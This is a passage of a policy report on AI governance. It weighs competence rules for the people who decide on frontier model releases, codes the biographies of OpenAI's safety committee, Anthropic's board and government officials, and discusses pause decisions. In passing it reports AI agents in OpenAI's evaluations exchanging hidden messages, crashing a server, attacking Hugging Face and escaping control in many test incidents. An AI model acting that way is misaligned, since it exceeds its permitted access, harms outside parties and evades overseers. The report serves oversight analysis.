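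- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms for the auditor and the committee, which require both to be independent but don't mention expertise. This is surprising because the arrangement closely resembles financial reporting, with its internal controls, outside auditors and audit committee. US companies already have to disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert. The Accord includes no similar disclosure about whether anyone on the new committee understands AI.

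The committee will need that understanding. In a dispute like Lena and Omar's over retraining, the directors could ask the auditor for advice, but the company chooses the auditor too. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies plan to agree on standards together, so they could still require expertise.

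| Provision | Whose competence it concerns | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, literacy (as adopted) | Staff who work with AI systems | Their employer |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | People who oversee high-risk systems | The company that uses the system |
| EU AI Act, scientific panel | The regulator's advisers | The European Commission |
| California, validation of auditors | Auditors | A process created by state law |
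| Illinois, safety audits | Nobody's directly, since the audit covers the company's safety work | – |
| White House Accord | Nobody's | – |

Congress is considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that shares many of the Accord's principles, including strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. A law that made the committees compulsory wouldn't ensure that their members were competent unless it also set a standard of competence for them.

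### Which parts of these regimes would suit AI companies?

The ECB's experience thresholds would suit AI decision-makers badly. In November 2026, the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is less than ten years old, and METR introduced its time-horizon measure only in 2025. A ten-year rule would therefore give full credit for years spent on older technology, and might exclude a researcher who has spent the past four years testing language models. Bankers' knowledge also goes out of date, but some skills they learned in 2016, such as reading a balance sheet, still apply.

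A requirement for recent experience makes more sense, and both the ECB and the FAA have one. For AI, a regulator might ask for a year of relevant work within the last two or three. But the people with the most recent experience of frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, or have just left and may still own shares. A bank can recruit an experienced director from many other banks, but there are only about ten leading AI developers. Strict rules on recent experience and conflicts of interest could together exclude nearly everyone outside government and a few research organisations.

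Examiners also need questions with agreed answers. A banking supervisor can tell when a candidate has misread the bank's accounts, because accounting has settled rules. AI has fewer settled answers, so an examiner would have to ask only questions whose answers most specialists can agree on, such as how much a small test can prove and what an evaluator's contract allowed it to see.

With that limit, interviews about a company's own documents could work well. The ECB asks candidates about their bank's financial information, and an AI regulator could ask them about their company's system card. The workload would be small. If ten developers each had 15 directors and executives with a say in releases, the regulator would interview 150 people at first. If a tenth of them were replaced each year, it would interview about 15 a year after that, compared with the ECB's 1,672 assessments in 2025. But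 the regulator would need interviewers who knew the subject at least as well as the candidates, and AI companies can pay such people far more than a government can.

An AI regulator would also have to work faster than the ECB, which takes 113 days on average to assess a nominee. If OpenAI had nominated a director on 1 September 2026, when it placed Astra at the Critical level, an assessment of that length would have ended on 23 December. By then the company had planned and shelved another model. The regulator could let directors start work before it decides, as some European countries do, but an unsuitable person might then take part in a release decision that nobody can reverse.

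The UK's statement of responsibilities would be the easiest part to copy, because it doesn't require agreement on what AI experts should know. A developer would have to tell the regulator who decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and who can stop a launch. The regulator could later ask those people what evidence they relied on. However, people who expect blame may protect themselves by collecting paperwork or following an adviser's recommendation, even when their own judgement is better.

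## What do public records show about the people who decide at AI companies and in government?

AI developers publish more about how they make safety decisions than about who makes them. Their safety frameworks name roles and committees but usually not the people in them. OpenAI has announced most appointments to the board committee that can stop a release, so outsiders can at least apply the coding rules to its members.

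### Who can release or pause a model?

The table below draws on the companies' 2024 and 2025 safety frameworks. Some details may be out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and the other companies may also have changed their procedures.

| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designates, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
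| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | The management and board of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Senior leaders whom the framework doesn't name | The board and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive |
| xAI | Management, with a "risk owner" for each main danger | Elon Musk, who controls xAI's parent company, SpaceX |

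At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, one or two founders hold a majority of the votes and can replace the directors. The average expertise of those boards is therefore a poor measure of the expertise of whoever has final authority. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen examine Musk's conflicts of interest at xAI and discuss requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on safety and security.

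OpenAI already has such a committee, but its published documents are inconsistent about who does what. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, points out that the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the company's restructuring, and doesn't mention that the committee can stop a release. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

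Staff far below board level make some pause decisions. At OpenAI, automated alerts now go to researchers and security engineers, who pause an agent's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to The Next Web (2026). On 27 June 2026, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". About two weeks later, agents from OpenAI's evaluations attacked Hugging Face. The June decision may have been one of the most important pause decisions of the year, but a study of directors' biographies would miss everyone who took part in it.

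A US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary overrule an AI company's decision-makers and order the company to shut down a model after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in September.

### The members of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI (2024) set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 under four directors: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. None of the four was a machine-learning researcher, although several of OpenAI's technical staff also sat on the committee. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Fortune (2024) reported that in September Altman left the committee and it gained the power to delay launches. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

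The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Most directors sit on both boards, but Kolter sits only on the Foundation's and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, would join its board and the committee on the same terms as Kolter. He joined about a week after OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level, so anyone who used the committee's later membership to assess that decision would overstate the committee's expertise at the time.

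The committee now probably has five members. It had four in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) confirms that Kolter, D'Angelo and Nakasone were members in June 2026. The fourth member was probably Seligman, who was on the committee in September 2024 and was still a director in June 2026. But two more directors joined in July, and one of them could have replaced her.

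### Coding the five biographies

The table applies MIT CISR's word list and MSCI's three definitions, all from 2024. The texts for Kolter and Christiano are OpenAI's official announcements. The texts for the other three are short Inside Philanthropy profiles, which aren't official biographies and were written with help from AI. Some verdicts are guesses because the full rules aren't public. The table also assumes that one matching word is enough to meet MIT CISR's criterion.

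| Member | MIT CISR | MSCI direct | MSCI transferable | MSCI ancillary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Uncertain | No | Probably | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Probably | No | Doubtful | Probably |
| Nicole Seligman | Probably not | No | No | Doubtful |

These verdicts describe published texts about the five people. They don't show what any of them knows.

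**Kolter** passes easily because OpenAI (2024) describes his work on AI safety and on testing how robust models are. But The Information lists him only as "Carnegie Mellon University professor", which wouldn't count as AI expertise under any of these rules. A researcher who coded that list would find nobody with direct expertise among the four people who were probably members at the time.

**Christiano** led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. His transferable expertise counts as doubtful only because the official biography doesn't mention his degrees. Raj mentions a bachelor's degree in mathematics in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, but MSCI's example of transferable expertise is an advanced degree. Christiano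 also has a doctorate in computer science, which both texts omit. The omission would matter only to a study that reported each type of expertise separately.

**D'Angelo** runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was once Facebook's chief technology officer. The Facebook job suggests transferable expertise, but whether MIT CISR would count him as AI-savvy depends on whether its list includes a term for that post. A search that accepted partial words would find "AI" in "OpenAI" and count every OpenAI director as AI-savvy. The profile doesn't mention that Quora operates Poe, a service that gives users access to AI chatbots. Adding this might change his rating for direct expertise from "no" to "yes", since MSCI's definition includes applying AI.

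**Nakasone** led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. He probably passes the keyword test because his profile says his expertise fits the Foundation's interest in "AI resilience", which is a bad reason because the phrase describes the Foundation's grants. MSCI's definitions don't suit him well either. The closest category is ancillary expertise, whose examples are data privacy and intellectual property law, but someone who has run a military cyber force may be better placed than most machine-learning researchers to understand the evidence that Astra could break out of a browser.

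**Seligman** is a litigator who, as Sony's general counsel, managed the aftermath of the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures. One coder might classify that as data security experience and another as crisis management. Neither label would cover her legal experience, which may help a committee that has to interpret the wording of a threshold.

If these board rules also applied to committees, this committee would have met MSCI's standard of one expert since Kolter joined. It would probably meet MIT CISR's standard of three, although before Christiano joined that depended on counting D'Angelo as an expert. MSCI also tests directors' motivation, usually by requiring them to own shares. That test would suit the committee badly because its members have a duty to OpenAI's mission, and under the restructuring agreements directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

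Judging by its members' backgrounds, the committee looks well suited to its job. Two members have done the kind of research that system cards describe, and a third has led large cyber operations. Few boards in the earlier counts have comparable experience. It is less certain how much the members see.

### What did the committee see and do?

The best evidence of the committee's work is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that on many other occasions it had caused a delay by asking for more information before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back.

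The committee's two formal delays are more informative than any of the five biographies because they show that it used its power. To judge whether it used that power well, we would need to know which models it delayed, what worried the members, and whether the extra time changed anything. We would also need to know how many models it reviewed, since two delays in five reviews would mean something different from two in fifty.

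Much less is known about what the committee did before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but didn't understand why this mattered. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain says it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events. The members' expertise couldn't have helped if nobody told them.

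In November 2026 California's attorney general sued both the company and the Foundation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem found at every major AI lab. A trial might reveal how many of the incidents the committee knew about.

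The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading each one for a minute would take almost 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work, so even expert members have to rely on someone else to choose what they read.

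Committee members also need employees who will speak to them frankly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment teams. They said that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI had communicated about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of a dispute. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, so a committee member might have wanted to consult him. If people like him become more cautious, the committee could lose information, and its members' biographies would not show the loss.

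Christiano (2026) published his own views in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He thought full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. That range is honest about his uncertainty, but it is too wide to be much use for judging his calibration.

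No similar document explains how the committee reasoned about a particular model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems gave the public explanation. Without revealing secrets, OpenAI could publish details such as the number of reviews, the hours each member spent on them, who briefed the members, and whether they could question staff without a manager present. Not For Private Gain has asked that some of this information, including when and how the committee used its authority, appear in the annual report that OpenAI must publish under its agreements with state attorneys general.

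### Anthropic's board and trust

At Anthropic, more of the technical expertise on the board belongs to the person whom the board oversees. In February 2026 the board had six members:

| Director | Background | Probable MSCI type |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive; former head of research at OpenAI | Direct |
| Daniela Amodei | President; former head of safety and policy at OpenAI | Ancillary, perhaps direct |
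| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of the data software company Confluent | Transferable |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; master's degree in computer science | Transferable |
| Yasmin Razavi | Technology investor | None |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | None |

Dario Amodei was the only machine-learning researcher on the board. His knowledge should help him make release decisions, but it can't give the board an independent check on them, because he makes those decisions himself. Razavi would probably count as an expert under MSCI's 2026 rule, which accepts directing investments in AI as evidence of expertise.

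The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. In 2025 the four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Richard Fontaine, who ran organisations working on global health, development, effective altruism and national security. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who has worked on AI policy, joined in January 2026. None of the five would have direct expertise under MSCI's definition, and Cuéllar is the clearest case of ancillary expertise.

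This is less worrying than it would be on OpenAI's committee, because the trustees choose directors and don't review models. They mainly need to recognise expertise in other people. However, by February they had helped choose a board that, judging by its members' biographies, had no machine-learning researcher among its independent directors.

OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions on pausing in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI introduced new safety practices because of Astra's cyber capabilities, while Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. To challenge that conclusion, an Anthropic director would have had to find the report's weak points or know whom to ask.

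### The officials

Governments mostly chose administrators to run the bodies they set up to evaluate AI, and researchers to work under them. Oliver Ilott, the first director of the UK's AI Security Institute, was a civil servant who had worked in the Prime Minister's office. His senior staff included Geoffrey Irving, who had done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy, led the US institute until February 2025. Lucilla Sioli, the first head of the EU AI Office, is an economist who had worked on digital policy at the European Commission for many years.

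None of these three would have direct expertise under MSCI's 2024 definition, but Kelly and Sioli would probably count as AI experts under its 2026 rule, which accepts policy work and regulatory oversight. A rule that counted only the head of each body would also miss Irving. The arrangement seems reasonable for an organisation whose head mostly hires people, negotiates access with companies and defends a budget, as long as the researchers can tell ministers directly when a test was inadequate.

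When Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, some staff at its parent agency reportedly objected because they were concerned that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. His supporters could point to his research record, but it wasn't evidence that he was unbiased.

Christiano still advises the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since joining OpenAI's committee, he has had to recuse himself from all of the center's model evaluations and from everything there related to OpenAI. OpenAI has therefore gained an expert evaluator, while the government has lost some of his help. Because so few people are qualified to do this work, overseers may often have to draw experts away from one another.

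### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. *Who is Jay Clayton?* in the Financial Express states that he is "not an AI researcher or technology executive". He spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped establish the cybersecurity practice, and chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

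Clayton's biography would probably pass a keyword test because it mentions cybersecurity and digital assets. Under MSCI's 2024 definitions, he would have at most ancillary expertise, since his engineering degree is only a bachelor's.

The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton, a Trump loyalist* also credits him with a master's degree in economics from King's College, London. His SEC biography listed the University of Cambridge instead, and the newspaper seems to have confused King's College, London with the Cambridge college of the same name. Cambridge awards its MA to holders of its bachelor's degree after a few years, without further study or exams. An economics degree doesn't affect how his AI expertise is coded, but treating a Cambridge MA as a separate qualification could turn someone's bachelor's in computing into an "advanced degree".

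The public case for choosing Clayton was more about security and loyalty than technical knowledge. Financial Express emphasises his intelligence post and cybersecurity experience, while The Indian Express describes his ties to Trump. When Trump announced plans to hire someone, the criterion he published was "Only High I.Q. individuals need apply!" General intelligence probably helps people learn a new subject, but 120 days is a short time to learn one while running the US intelligence agencies.

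Clayton will therefore depend heavily on advice. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. Of these groups, the AI companies almost certainly know the most about frontier models and have the most to lose from regulation. We will learn more about the task force's expertise from the names and previous employers of its technical staff than from Clayton's biography.

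### How much do legislators know about AI?

Few studies have tested legislators' knowledge, and the Royal Statistical Society's survey of British MPs covered statistics, not AI. Sophia Hatz and her colleagues surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, and many said they felt underprepared and inadequately informed to make decisions about AI. Their answers suggest that officials want help, but self-ratings barely correlate with test scores, so they can't be used to identify which officials need it most.

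Legislators' biographies have the same problems as directors'. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence from the 1990s, which would make him an expert under MSCI's 2026 rule. Don Beyer, a Democrat, enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. The rule wouldn't count his studies until he finished the degree, even though his courses covered much newer methods than Obernolte's could have.

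Legislators ask companies many of their questions in public, which leaves a kind of evidence that directors rarely leave. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions. OpenAI's answer left out the logs of what its agents had done, and Congressman Greg Casar called the omission deeply concerning. He was right to want the logs, because they would let outside specialists check OpenAI's account.

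Specialists could score such questions without knowing who asked them, giving credit for those that identify a missing test or an unsupported claim. Staff probably write most of the letters, so the scores would describe a legislator's office more than the legislator. Follow-up questions in live hearings would be better evidence of what legislators themselves understand, because they have to respond to an answer they have just heard.
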